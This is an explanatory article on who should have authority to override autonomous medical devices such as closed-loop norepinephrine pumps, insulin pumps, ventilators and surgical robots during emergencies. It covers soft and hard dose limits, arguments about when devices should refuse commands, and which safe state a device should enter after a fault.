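# Who can override an autonomous medical device in an emergency

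## Autonomous medical devices and the people around them

An autonomous medical device makes some treatment decisions or performs some tasks with little or no human action at the time. Insulin pumps that set their own dose are probably the most familiar example. Others are implanted defibrillators, self-adjusting ventilators, systems that control an anaesthetic or a blood pressure drug, and robots that carry out part of an operation, which are mostly still in laboratories. People choose these devices, set their goals and switch them on. The devices then run without further instruction for anywhere from a few minutes to years.

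An override is a human action that stops, suspends, changes or replaces what an autonomous medical device is doing. On a quiet ward, the nurse at the bed can usually do this by pressing a button. In an emergency, the nearest person may never have used the device, the person who understands it may be in another building, and two people may send it contradictory commands. Whose command should take priority depends a good deal on how the device works and how much it does alone.

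### The closed loop

Many autonomous devices are closed-loop, meaning they measure something in the patient's body and automatically adjust treatment in response. When a patient's blood pressure falls during abdominal surgery, for example, the usual remedy is to pump norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, continuously into a vein. An anaesthetist controlling the pump by hand reads the monitor, changes the pump's rate, waits for the effect and reads the monitor again.

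A closed-loop system hands that cycle to a computer. A sensor, typically attached to a thin tube in an artery, measures the pressure. A control algorithm compares the reading with the target that the clinician entered, computes a new infusion rate and sends it to the pump, which engineers call the actuator. The drug changes the patient's blood pressure, the sensor registers the change, and the cycle repeats. Several of the systems now in trials build on a standard formula, proportional–integral–derivative control:

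rate = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of e over time) + K₃ × (speed at which e is changing)

Here e is the gap between the target and the measured pressure. The K₁ term responds to the current gap. The K₂ term builds up while a small shortfall persists, and so removes it. The K₃ term makes the pump ease off before the pressure overshoots. The three constants set how strongly each term affects the pump.

Rinehart and colleagues tested a similar controller on 250 simulated cases, according to the *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018*. It kept blood pressure within 5 mmHg of a 70 mmHg target 99.5% of the time when the simulated patients' condition was stable and 88.6% of the time when it varied. Results in real patients have been similar. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, a feasibility study of 12 surgical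 patients, the system kept systolic pressure within 10% of a 130 mmHg target for a median of 92.4% of the operation.

*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) compares closed-loop control with manual adjustment across six randomised trials with 215 patients. Closed-loop control kept patients at their target for about 34 percentage points more of the time and reduced the time with low blood pressure by about 18 percentage points. Whether patients fare better as a result is still unknown. The pooled risk ratio for major adverse events was 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 3.44, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Most of the trials lasted a few hours or a single operation, so they provide little evidence about rare emergencies.

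The algorithm responds to the pressure reading, which can be wrong. If the sensor slips from its mount and hangs below the level of the heart, it reads too high, and the controller cuts the norepinephrine while the patient's true pressure falls. A correct reading can also hide a problem. When a patient bleeds internally, the controller may hold the pressure at its target for some time by giving more and more norepinephrine, so the number on the screen looks reassuring. Someone has to notice that the dose is climbing or that the patient is pale.

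### From full human control to full autonomy

In August 2026 Agler, an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, set out the agency's thinking on autonomous devices. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026) describes a range from full human control to full autonomy, with examples that include closed-loop ventilators, closed-loop anaesthesia, automatic insulin delivery and autonomous tasks in robotic surgery. Agler's definition also covers implanted cardiac devices that detect and correct abnormal rhythms, and software that helps to read medical images. The imaging software is only marginally relevant to emergency override because a clinician still decides how to act on its output, whereas a pump or defibrillator acts on the body directly.

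Goldman (2023), in *Remote Control of Medical Devices*, a poster for an anaesthesiologists' meeting, drew finer distinctions by adapting the six levels that engineers use for self-driving vehicles. At level 0 the human provider does everything, and at level 5 the system can do whatever a human caregiver could, under all conditions. At level 2 the device does part of the work while a person keeps watching. At level 3 the device also does some of the watching, but a person must be ready to take back control on request. At level 4 nobody needs to take back control as long as the device stays within the conditions it was designed for.

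| Device | What it does by itself | What people still do | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surgical robot | Reproduces the surgeon's hand movements | Make every decision and movement | Near full human control |
| Anaesthesia system, fixed depth | Adjusts one drug to hold a set depth | Watch the patient and do the rest | Level 2 |
| Anaesthesia system, whole course | Moves the patient from induction through to waking | Stay ready to take over | Level 3 |
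| Automatic insulin delivery | Sets the dose from a glucose sensor | Stay ready to take over | Level 3 |
| Ventilator with automatic oxygen control | Adjusts oxygen to hold a blood oxygen target | Start it in suitable patients and respond if it reaches a limit | Level 4 |
| Implanted defibrillator | Detects a dangerous rhythm and delivers a shock | Program it beforehand and review the record afterwards | Probably level 4 |

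Goldman assigned the levels for anaesthesia, insulin and oxygen. The other two levels apply the same criteria to devices that are not among the poster's examples, and the defibrillator's level is debatable.

The levels are less tidy than they look. In Goldman's own examples at level 4, the system notifies the caregiver if it cannot reach its target or if the dose passes a preset limit, and control may then revert to that caregiver. So a person has to be available even where, by definition, nobody need take over. What the level describes is normal running, and emergencies mostly happen outside it. (What the device should do if no caregiver answers is a matter of its fallback mode, the mode it enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control.)

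A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, splits autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. The blood pressure controller does all four within a target that a clinician chose. The distinction matters in surgery, where a robot can execute a plan very well without having generated or selected it.

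### How far surgical autonomy has come

In hospitals, surgeons still control nearly all robotic soft-tissue surgery. On the da Vinci, the dominant system, a surgeon at a console moves the camera and every instrument. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorted the robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 on a five-level surgical scale. According to figures in *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, which seem to come from that review, about 86% of cleared robots are at level 1, where the surgeon keeps complete control, and 6% reach level 3, where the robot performs a task alone under supervision. Some systems are beginning to automate small parts of surgery. Agler's examples include Moon Surgical's Maestro system, which moves the camera automatically to keep an instrument centred in the view.

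Some machines have cut or destroyed tissue by themselves for years. *Surgery 4.0* lists laser eye surgery, robotic milling of bone for joint implants, and radiosurgery, in which a robotic platform delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. It rates all three at level 4 on the scale it uses. In each case, a clinician approves a plan and the machine carries it out. At a conference covered in Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026), Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said that testers can judge a machine with a fixed plan largely by its precision and repeatability, but that for a machine that chooses its next move, they must also sample the anatomy and circumstances it may meet.

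*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from Johns Hopkins, describes the best-known attempt at a soft-tissue robot that chooses its own moves. The system has two layers. A high-level model takes in camera images and produces an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. A low-level model turns the instruction into movements of the robot's arms. The team reported success on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, with no human intervention. The organs were outside the body and had not been used in training.

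The robot in *SRT-H* (2025) did the clipping and cutting portion of a gallbladder removal, according to the project page, though accounts often overstate this as removing the gallbladder in 17 steps. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the 17 tasks in its description of the training data: one grasp of the gallbladder, six clips, two cuts, and eight returns to the starting position. People had already dissected the tissue to expose the duct and the artery. They had also excluded about 10% of the specimens from the training data because of abnormal anatomy, but may not have done the same for the eight test organs. During the tests, the robot paused for people to load clips and change tools, and it was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the paper.

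If each of the 17 tasks independently succeeded 99% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only about 84% of the time, which is why the team put so much effort into recovery from small mistakes. Eight successes out of eight is a small sample, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 63% to 100%. The team argues that such systems will make mistakes and should remain easy for people to steer, for instance by spoken correction.

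*The surgeon's third hand* (CUHK, 2025) describes a robot at the Chinese University of Hong Kong that trained in a simulator and then held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in live animals. In September 2026, a Seoul team reported recording surgeons' hand-held instruments during appendix operations on four rabbits, training a system on 849 of those recordings, and running it on four other live rabbits (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). In three of the second group, the system grasped, lifted and cut the appendix without the surgeon touching the instruments. It cut by electrosurgery, which heats tissue by passing a high-frequency current through it. All four rabbits in that group survived the week of follow-up.

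In that experiment, a surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, told the system by keypress which phase of the operation it was in, and could take back control at any moment. The surgeon had to identify the phase because the software's estimate matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm at the handover, and people finished the operation by hand. For these reasons, Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. In the successful runs, the robot had control for 15 to 34 seconds and applied the cutting current for three to five seconds. Agler lists among the risks of autonomy an error that the machine carries out before the user can interrupt it, and at these speeds the surgeon's ability to take over may offer little protection.

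Unberath also showed part of a gallbladder operation that a robot performed on a live pig, Health Data Management reported in November 2026. None of this has reached ordinary patients. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) says autonomous surgery "remains largely confined to academic research". In *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, Nordqvist (2026) summarises a May 2026 review, according to which the advanced soft-tissue demonstrations were in animals and excised organs. For the next few years, then, the overrides that matter most in practice will probably be those for pumps, ventilators and implants.

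### One patient in danger, or a whole hospital

An emergency can mean that one patient is deteriorating. The device may have caused the problem, as when a faulty sensor makes a pump deliver the wrong dose, or it may be working as designed on a patient whose condition has changed. In either case the rest of the hospital still functions, so staff can call colleagues for help, check the records, and phone a specialist. But they have little time, and they may have trouble finding someone who knows the device.

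A hospital-wide emergency takes away much of that support. In a surge of patients, each nurse has more beds to watch. A fire may force staff to move patients along with their pumps and ventilators, or to leave a room altogether. After a power failure, the devices run only as long as their batteries last. A network failure can cut a central station off from an infusion pump while the pump keeps infusing. A cyberattack is worse in one respect, because staff can no longer be sure that a reading or a command is genuine. Disconnecting the devices to protect them also cuts off the people supervising remotely. The two kinds of emergency can coincide, as when a patient starts bleeding during a network failure.

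Surges are also one of the main arguments for autonomy. Agler notes that closed-loop ventilation could let caregivers manage more patients in a pandemic. In the same presentation, Agler warns that people who interact less with a device may lose track of what it and the patient are doing, and that clinicians may defer to a system even when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. Both problems seem most likely when one nurse is looking after many machines, so during a surge, when the hospital relies most on the devices, its staff would be least prepared to override them.

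### Who might step in

Bedside staff, such as nurses, doctors, anaesthetists and, in some countries, respiratory therapists, are the obvious candidates to override a device. They can see and touch the patient and reach the device's controls. As a last resort, they can often disconnect it and treat the patient by hand. However, they may not know the device well, for example when the nurse who answers an alarm at night has come from another ward.

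Remote specialists know more about the treatment but see less of the patient. They can advise by telephone or video, and some devices also accept commands through a data connection. Goldman distinguishes between controlling a device from the same room, from nearby and from far away. Goldman's suggested uses include raising a patient's oxygen or changing a blood pressure infusion from outside the room, and supporting staff in places that lack experts. Goldman adds that once a device accepts outside commands, either a person or an algorithm can send them. Someone at the bedside may therefore be unable to tell who or what has just changed the dose.

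Hospital command is the group of managers and senior clinicians who direct the response to a hospital-wide event. Unlike anyone at a single bedside, they can see which wards are overwhelmed and where the spare ventilators are. They mostly decide how to share out staff and equipment, and they are poorly placed to judge one patient's dose.

Engineers and IT staff maintain the equipment and the network. They do not normally make treatment decisions, but their actions can amount to one. For example, a technician who shuts down part of the network to contain a cyberattack may end remote supervision for every patient connected to it. The manufacturer understands the design better than anyone in the hospital, can supply a software fix, and may have its own connection to the device, but it knows little about the patient.

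The patient may also be able to intervene. Someone who has worn an insulin pump for years operates it daily without a clinician present, and when admitted to hospital may well understand it better than the ward staff. A patient under anaesthesia cannot intervene, and one whose defibrillator is about to fire may already be unconscious.

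## What an override is, and when a device may refuse one

The word "override" covers several powers, which a hospital can give to different people. Medical devices need at least the distinctions made in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts 361 requirements for teams of people and robots, with separate categories for overriding a robot or shutting it down, changing its configuration, choosing how much a person controls by hand, and restarting it after a stop.

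### Six powers over one infusion

Suppose a patient in intensive care has septic shock, in which an infection makes the blood pressure collapse. A closed-loop system infuses norepinephrine and adjusts the rate to hold the mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, at 65 mmHg. The people around this patient might want to do any of six things:

- Stop the infusion. No more drug enters the vein. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, so the pressure may fall fast.
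- Suspend automatic control. The pump keeps running at its present rate and the controller makes no changes until someone releases it. A nurse might do this while turning the patient, because movement disturbs the sensor.
- Take manual control. A person sets the rate and has to keep adjusting it.
- Change the target. The controller carries on, but now aims for 75 mmHg, say.
- Lock others out. The device ignores commands from elsewhere, such as a remote station, while one person works on it.
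- Restart automatic control. The controller starts setting the rate again.

A button marked "stop" could plausibly either stop the drug or merely suspend the controller, and for this patient the difference could be fatal.

The nurse at the bed needs to be able to suspend the controller and set the rate by hand at any hour. Changing the target pressure is different because the right target depends on the diagnosis. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) lists the goals that guidelines give for various emergencies. In septic shock, the goal is a mean pressure of about 65 mmHg. With a tear in the wall of the aorta, doctors try to bring the systolic (peak) pressure below 120 mmHg within 20 minutes. For an injured patient who is bleeding, the systolic goal before reaching hospital is 80 to 100 mmHg, or above 100 if there may be a brain injury. A wrong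 target is also hard to spot, because the controller will hold the pressure there and the display will look normal. So a hospital might reasonably let a doctor choose the target and let the nurse change it only within a range the doctor has set.

Other staff need less control over the device. A technician may have to change its configuration, but normally when no patient is attached. A lock is useful when an anaesthetist is managing a sudden bleed and needs to stop someone in another building from changing the dose. The lock becomes dangerous if the anaesthetist is called away, so it should probably expire automatically.

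Stopping a device and restarting it need different safeguards. Someone who stops or suspends a device often knows only that something is wrong, and may have seconds to act. The stop control should be obvious and need no password, though one confirmation seems sensible before stopping a drug like norepinephrine. Restarting is rarely as urgent, because by then a person is treating the patient by hand, so there is time for checks.

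The checks matter because the controller may have no record of what happened during manual control, such as a nurse giving another blood pressure drug by syringe. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), recommends that a device prompt the user for such information before automatic control resumes, so that its safety limits still hold. The first automatic dose could also be far too high if the controller kept adding up the gap between target and measured pressure while a person ran the pump, because that running sum (the integral term of its formula) may have grown very large. Designers therefore reset or freeze the sum during manual control.

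Industrial robotics has a similar rule. Under a standard that Mavridou and colleagues quote, a robot that has stopped after a failure may resume only after a deliberate restart from outside the space it shares with people. For an infusion, the nearest equivalent would be a restart by someone who has just looked at the sensor, the line and the patient, which a remote specialist cannot do alone.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

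Override authority is the recognised right to override a device. Ability is having the means and skill to do it, and responsibility is having to answer for what happens. The same person usually has all three, which makes them easy to confuse.

Suppose the patient on norepinephrine is awake, with a son at the bedside. The patient has authority over whether the infusion continues, because patients have the right to refuse treatment, but cannot reach the pump and answers to nobody for the outcome. The son is able to press the stop button but has no right to do so and no duty of care. The night nurse is responsible for keeping the patient safe until morning, but has neither authority nor ability if the hospital has restricted the controls to specialists and never gave the nurse the access code.

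The nurse's position is the one to worry about. A person should not have to answer for more than they are allowed to control, or have authority over more than they can handle. A hospital can break both rules without noticing. It buys a closed-loop system, limits the controls to staff with special training, and leaves the duty of watching the patient where it always was. (Whether the nurse would be legally liable is a separate matter.)

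Giving authority to someone who cannot act can also do harm, because other people may defer to that person instead of acting themselves. For example, if only the specialist may change the device's target, the staff at the bedside may wait for a call while the specialist drives to the hospital.

### Four tests for who should hold authority

According to RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a textbook from a society of regulatory professionals, a person needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a way to intervene in order to control a device that runs by itself. The two resulting tests for authority are who has the best information about the patient and who can act in time.

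A third test is whether the person overriding the device understands it. The clearest example in Harel's *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, a self-published essay on transport accidents, is the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran onto a reef off Cornwall in 1967. The captain saw the danger and tried to steer by hand, but by Harel's account, the crew had mistakenly selected an unfamiliar mode that disconnected the wheel from the rudder. They had the authority and knew where the reef was, but did not know what state the controls were in.

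The last test is whether the person who overrides the device will have to answer for the result. People who will have to explain a decision have a reason to check before they act and to keep watching afterwards.

| Party | Information about the patient | Acting in time | Understanding of the device | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside staff | Can examine the patient | Usually the fastest | Varies a lot | For this patient's care |
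| Remote specialist | Records and monitor data only | Depends on the link | Often good | For advice and commands given |
| Hospital command | Little | Slow for one patient | Little | For sharing out staff and equipment |
| Engineers and IT staff | Almost none | Fast for networks and power | Good on hardware and connections | For maintenance |
| Manufacturer | Almost none | Usually too slow | The best | For the design |
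| Patient | Symptoms and history | Only if awake and able | Excellent for a pump worn daily, otherwise slight | Bears the result, but answers to nobody |

The entries are generalisations, and a particular night may upset any of them. They do show that no party wins on all four tests.

A patient in hospital with pneumonia may have used an automatic insulin pump for years and know it better than anyone on the ward. The nurse can measure the patient's glucose and act at once, but may never have seen this model. A diabetes specialist understands both the illness and the pump, but may be at home asleep. The hospital holds the nurse and doctors accountable for mistakes, but the patient suffers the consequences. If the pump gives too much insulin, low blood sugar may leave the patient too confused to judge what the pump is doing.

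It is sensible to divide the powers. While alert, the patient could keep everyday control, including control of the target where the design allows it. The FDA guidance treats patients as possible users who may modify the target. The nurse could suspend or stop the pump whenever the patient seemed confused. Restarting it could require the specialist's approval, by telephone if necessary, with the nurse checking the sensor and the patient.

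This suggests weighting the tests differently for each power. Speed matters most for stopping the device, and a modest understanding of it is usually enough. Answerability and information about the patient should count for more when choosing a target. Restarting the device requires understanding it and reassessing the patient, which may take two people.

Whoever has the authority to override a device must also be able to act before the harm is done, however skilled they are. Sometimes nobody can act fast enough. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a robot for eye surgery, where real-time human control may add risk because the user cannot sense or decide well enough at the speed required. It suggests continuous oversight and later review of results instead. In such cases, the authority that matters belongs to whoever approves the plan beforehand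 and decides that the robot may begin.

### Soft limits and hard limits

Many infusion pumps, including ordinary ones without closed-loop control, have refused some commands for years. The hospital loads a drug library, a table of usual doses for each drug, into the pump. If someone enters a dose above a soft limit, the pump shows a warning, which the user can override by confirming the dose. If the dose is above a hard limit, the pump rejects it.

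Suppose the pump's drug library sets the soft limit for norepinephrine at 20 micrograms a minute and the hard limit at 60. If a nurse means to enter 5 but types 50, the pump gives a warning, which the nurse can override. If the nurse types 500, the pump blocks the entry. The tenfold error is more troubling because preventing the overdose then depends on whether the nurse takes the warning seriously.

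When an infusion pump gives a soft-limit alert, staff usually confirm the setting and continue. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, examined 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts for unusually large single changes of rate. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and all the data came from one type of pump. The figure was somewhat lower in neonatal intensive care, where staff overrode 8,075 of 10,168 alerts for doses above the soft maximum, or about 79%, according to *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*.

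Hard limits accounted for 68% of the events that Souza and colleagues counted as "good catches", in which an alert led someone to change the programming. This figure is weaker evidence for hard limits than it seems, because it partly reflects that definition. Nobody can override a hard-limit alert, so every one counted as a catch, whether or not the original dose would have hurt anyone.

Souza and colleagues could not tell how often the overrides were right, because their data had no clinical details. They point out that many alerts are expected, as when a clinician is deliberately raising a dose step by step, so a high override rate may reflect badly chosen limits as much as careless staff. The best available comparison comes from computerised prescribing. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a study in which actual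 and potential harm from drugs was much more common after overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate (16.5 per 100) than after appropriate ones (2.74 per 100). For dose alerts, which most resemble pump limits, the rates were closer, at 17.6 for inappropriate overrides and 11.1 for appropriate ones. Even appropriate overrides of dose alerts therefore carried a fair amount of risk, perhaps because patients who need unusual doses are very ill.

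Some refusals clearly prevented something bad. The neonatal study recorded 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, with doses up to 29 times the limit. The researchers reviewed 20 of them and judged that 15 were true discrepancies. The other five may have been attempts to prime the pump (quickly fill the tubing with fluid before treatment). If so, a quarter of the refusals in this small sample blocked a legitimate action.

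Dose limits are harder to set for norepinephrine and similar drugs because the right dose varies so much. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (2017) compared 19,377 pump entries for such drugs made before five hospitals introduced upper hard limits with 46,303 made afterwards. The alert rate fell, but that does not by itself mean that fewer patients received a wrong dose.

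The limits can also be wrong. Sriram and colleagues note that a user who selects the wrong drug from the library gets that drug's limits, and that the library itself may contain mistakes.

### When blocking beats warning

The FDA guidance gives an example of a limit that few people would dispute. A device that automatically controls oxygen and anaesthetic gas should not deliver less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in ordinary air, because the patient could get too little oxygen. This limit applies to the control algorithm, so a designer still has to decide whether a clinician may go lower by hand. There is no reason to do so for nearly all patients, so a device that refused would almost never be wrong. But doctors have sometimes deliberately given newborns with certain heart defects slightly less than 21% to limit blood flow to the lungs.

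Most limits are less clear-cut, and designers of automation often invoke the principle that the human must always have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) dispute this principle in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, using cars as their example. If a driver fails to brake, a warning prevents the accident only if the computer detects both the danger and the failure to brake, and the driver then responds. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so it prevents more accidents. But if the computer detects a danger that isn't there, a warning is merely annoying, whereas automatic braking may cause a collision from behind.

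Another example, closer to a clinician entering a dangerous dose, is a driver who starts to change lanes into the path of a faster car. Soft protection stiffens the steering wheel but the driver can still turn it, while under hard protection the driver's steering has no effect for a while. Soft and hard limits on pumps work in much the same way.

Carried over to a pump, the reasoning says that blocking does better than warning when

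p × d × (1 − h) × H > (1 − p) × f × C

Here p is the share of commands that are dangerous, d is the chance that the device flags a dangerous command, h is the chance that the clinician heeds the warning, and H is the harm a dangerous command would do. On the right, f is the chance that the device flags a proper command, and C is the harm done by refusing it. The formula leaves out any harm from needless warnings, which favors warnings, since people who see many of them learn to click through.

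Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the device flags 90% of the dangerous commands and 1% of the proper ones, and clinicians heed half of the warnings about dangerous commands. Out of 100,000 commands, warnings would stop 45 dangerous ones. Blocking would stop 90, but it would also refuse 999 proper commands. Blocking is worth doing only if a dangerous command is, on average, more than about 22 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. A 29-fold overdose in a newborn may well be that harmful, but a dose slightly above the usual range almost certainly isn't.

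An emergency probably raises f, because unusual doses become more common. It also raises C, because a patient in cardiac arrest cannot wait while someone reprograms a pump. A limit that makes sense on a quiet ward may therefore be wrong during a resuscitation, although stressed staff may pay less attention to warnings, which is a reason to keep the limit.

### The argument for refusal

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, make a more general case that machines should sometimes disobey. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

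1. People build autonomous machines to be useful, so a machine should normally do what its user asks.
2. Some commands come from error, from malice or from an incomplete understanding of the situation.
3. A machine that obeyed all of these would sometimes do harm, so a safe machine must be able to refuse.
4. Refusing is responsible only if the machine gives reasons that justify the refusal, which the user can then examine.
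5. Machines are sometimes wrong as well, so people must be able to override at least some refusals.

One proposal is that designers should build machines that can refuse an instruction, give the reason, and let the user overrule the refusal in some cases but not others. Infusion pumps already do this in a crude way, with soft limits that users can override and hard limits that they cannot, although a message such as "dose exceeds maximum" explains little.

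Deciding which refusals should stand is the difficult part. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user override a refusal when the danger is to that user, but not when it is to others nearby, who cannot consent to it. If the machine refuses in order to protect itself or because it has more important work, the user could override it only in an emergency. A user could also force it to break a legal or ethical norm, after understanding the violation and accepting liability for it.

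Their medical example doesn't fit this scheme very well. A surgical robot refuses a risky approach that the surgeon considers necessary, and they treat this as a case of danger to the user, where the human should be able to insist. But the surgeon is the user, and the danger is to the patient. An anaesthetised patient, like a worker standing near a factory robot, can't consent in the moment. If a refusal is final because the person in danger can't consent, the surgeon should not be able to override this one.

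That conclusion seems wrong, probably because a surgeon, unlike a factory operator, acts on the patient's behalf, with the patient's prior consent and a duty of care. So medicine needs an additional category for harm to someone the user is treating. In that category, a device that refuses a command should usually give way to the treating clinician, but less readily than if the clinician were risking only their own safety.

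A more basic problem is that, even if some commands are mistaken, it does not follow that machines should refuse them unless the machines can tell which ones are mistaken. Slavkovik and colleagues list this ability among their assumptions, but a present-day pump only compares a number with a table.

### The unusual patient

A limit reflects what is right for most patients, and the patients who need something else are often the sickest. Under FDA guidance, manufacturers should identify where clinicians would rely on a comprehensive assessment of the patient but the device uses a single measured variable. In an experiment by Sriram and colleagues, for example, a system controlled blood pressure in two anaesthetised pigs. The pig that received norepinephrine was within 5 mmHg of the target only about 57% of the time on average. It had probably lost a lot of blood during surgery, which the controller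 could not have detected from the pressure reading, and the researchers say that a transfusion would have been a better treatment.

A device that refused any target below a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg would be right to do so for most people with septic shock. But if an injured patient is still bleeding, doctors may deliberately keep the pressure low because a higher one might dislodge the clots. The device would then be applying the rule to a patient it doesn't suit, and a clinician who knew about the injury would have to find a way around the refusal.

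A device cannot tell a justified exception from a typing error, since each is a number outside the range. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that users who want to override a refusal should supply their authorisation and accept liability. That establishes who is giving the command, but an authorised doctor can still misplace a decimal point. Confirmation from a second clinician would better distinguish exceptions from errors, if one is free and there is time to get it.

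Harel thinks automation should overrule a person only when immediate action is needed to prevent an accident. Some of the experts Mavridou and colleagues interviewed also thought that robots must sometimes supersede people temporarily, especially under time pressure. But a wrongful refusal also does the most harm under time pressure. Harel concedes that the lessons from accidents seem to conflict. By his account, the autopilot in a 1988 Air France crash did not obey the pilot's command to pull up, while in another in 2009 the autopilot disconnected itself and left the pilots confused.

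Refusing a particular dose is different from refusing to give up control, and it can be reasonable if the clinician has another way to treat the patient. Pumps generally provide one. A clinician who reaches a hard limit can often program the infusion in a basic mode that bypasses the drug library. Staff bypassed the library for about 4% of the infusions in Souza and colleagues' data, a figure that includes bypasses for any reason. Some systems also provide break-glass access, which lifts restrictions immediately and records the use. These options leave the final decision with the clinician, but they add work and reduce protections.

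Refusing to give up control is much harder to defend. A device that will neither deliver what the clinician wants nor let the clinician take over removes the only safeguard against its own mistakes about the patient. The FDA guidance recommends that a device in fallback mode not impede a user who is trying to take over safely. The case for applying this rule during normal operation is nearly as strong, because a device that has misjudged its patient may not detect a fault.

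## What a device should do when nobody takes over

Giving up control helps the patient only if someone is there to take it. For example, a closed-loop pump may lose its blood pressure signal at night and sound an alarm that nobody answers for several minutes. What happens to the patient in those minutes depends on the safe state the designer chose, which is the condition the device should enter after a fault to do the patient the least harm.

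When nobody takes over, there may be no harmless option. Many medical devices supply something that the patient's body cannot, and switching them off takes it away. A bench saw or a factory robot, by contrast, is nearly always safe when switched off.

### When "off" is the wrong state

When automatic control fails, the device can stop, hold its last output, or continue at a preset level. The table compares these options for six treatments. The times are rough clinical figures, and individual patients can fall well outside them.

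| Treatment | If it stops | If it holds its last output | If it continues at a preset level | How soon harm can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid infusion | Pain returns, breathing recovers | Dangerous if breathing is already slowing | Safer only if the level is low | Minutes to hours from too much, hours from too little |
| Insulin pump, type 1 diabetes | Blood sugar rises, then acids build up in the blood | Blood sugar may drop too far after a large correction | Usually safe at the wearer's background rate | An hour or two from too much, several hours from too little |
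| Norepinephrine | Blood pressure falls | Adequate until the patient's needs change | Much the same, if the level is well chosen | A few minutes |
| Ventilator, patient not breathing | Oxygen runs out | Usually adequate for a while | Usually adequate for a while | A few minutes |
| Pacemaker, no reliable natural rhythm | The heart may stop | Steady beat at the last rate | Steady beat at a safe rate | Seconds |
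| Robot holding an instrument in tissue | The arm goes limp or locks | Moving tissue may tear | A light preset grip may slip | Seconds, or never |

The opioid infusion is most like the bench saw. Too much of the drug suppresses breathing, so a pump without a reliable reading of the patient's breathing should usually stop. Even then, the drug already in the body keeps acting, and the patient may need an antidote or help with breathing, which only a person can give. Remifentanil is one exception to stopping the pump. It wears off within minutes, so stopping it during surgery could leave the patient in pain and moving while the surgeon is cutting.

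Too much insulin does harm faster than too little, which is a reason to give less when the right dose is uncertain. But a pump should not stop delivery for long, because people with type 1 diabetes who wear one generally use only fast-acting insulin and have almost no reserve once it stops. Automatic insulin systems therefore commonly return to the wearer's programmed background rate when they lose the glucose sensor's signal.

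For blood pressure drugs, the safe state depends on which drug the pump is delivering. Norepinephrine has a half-life of about 2.4 minutes, according to Sriram and colleagues, so blood pressure soon falls if the infusion stops. They also tested their control system with clevidipine, which lowers blood pressure and takes 5 to 15 minutes to wear off. Most patients can tolerate high pressure for a while better than very low pressure, so after the same fault a pump might reasonably continue norepinephrine but stop clevidipine. One exception is a patient with a torn aorta, because rising pressure may extend the tear.

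A ventilator that holds its last settings is far better than one that stops, provided the settings were reasonable. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) notes that a controller trying to reach a carbon dioxide target may need breaths large enough to injure the lungs. Many modern systems therefore put hard limits on volume and pressure. Fixed settings can keep a patient alive for a time, but a clinician still has to come because, as the review also points out, a ventilator on fixed settings cannot respond if the patient gets worse.

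A patient whose heart depends on a pacemaker may faint about ten seconds after pacing stops. When electrical interference prevents a pacemaker from detecting the heart's own beats, the device typically switches to pacing at a fixed rate, whether or not the heart is beating on its own. An ill-timed pulse can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm, but designers accept that small risk because without pacing the heart may not beat.

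"Stop" is an ambiguous command for a surgical robot. Cutting the power may let the arm go limp, or brakes may lock it in place. A locked arm holds a clamp steady, but if it is gripping tissue that moves with each breath, the tissue may tear. Opening the grip could release a bleeding vessel. Pulling the instrument out requires the robot to move again when its information may be unreliable. The best choice depends on what the instrument was doing, so it can change from one second to the next.

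### Fallback mode, step by step

After a fault, a device reaches its safe state through fallback mode. The FDA guidance takes the term from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop devices.

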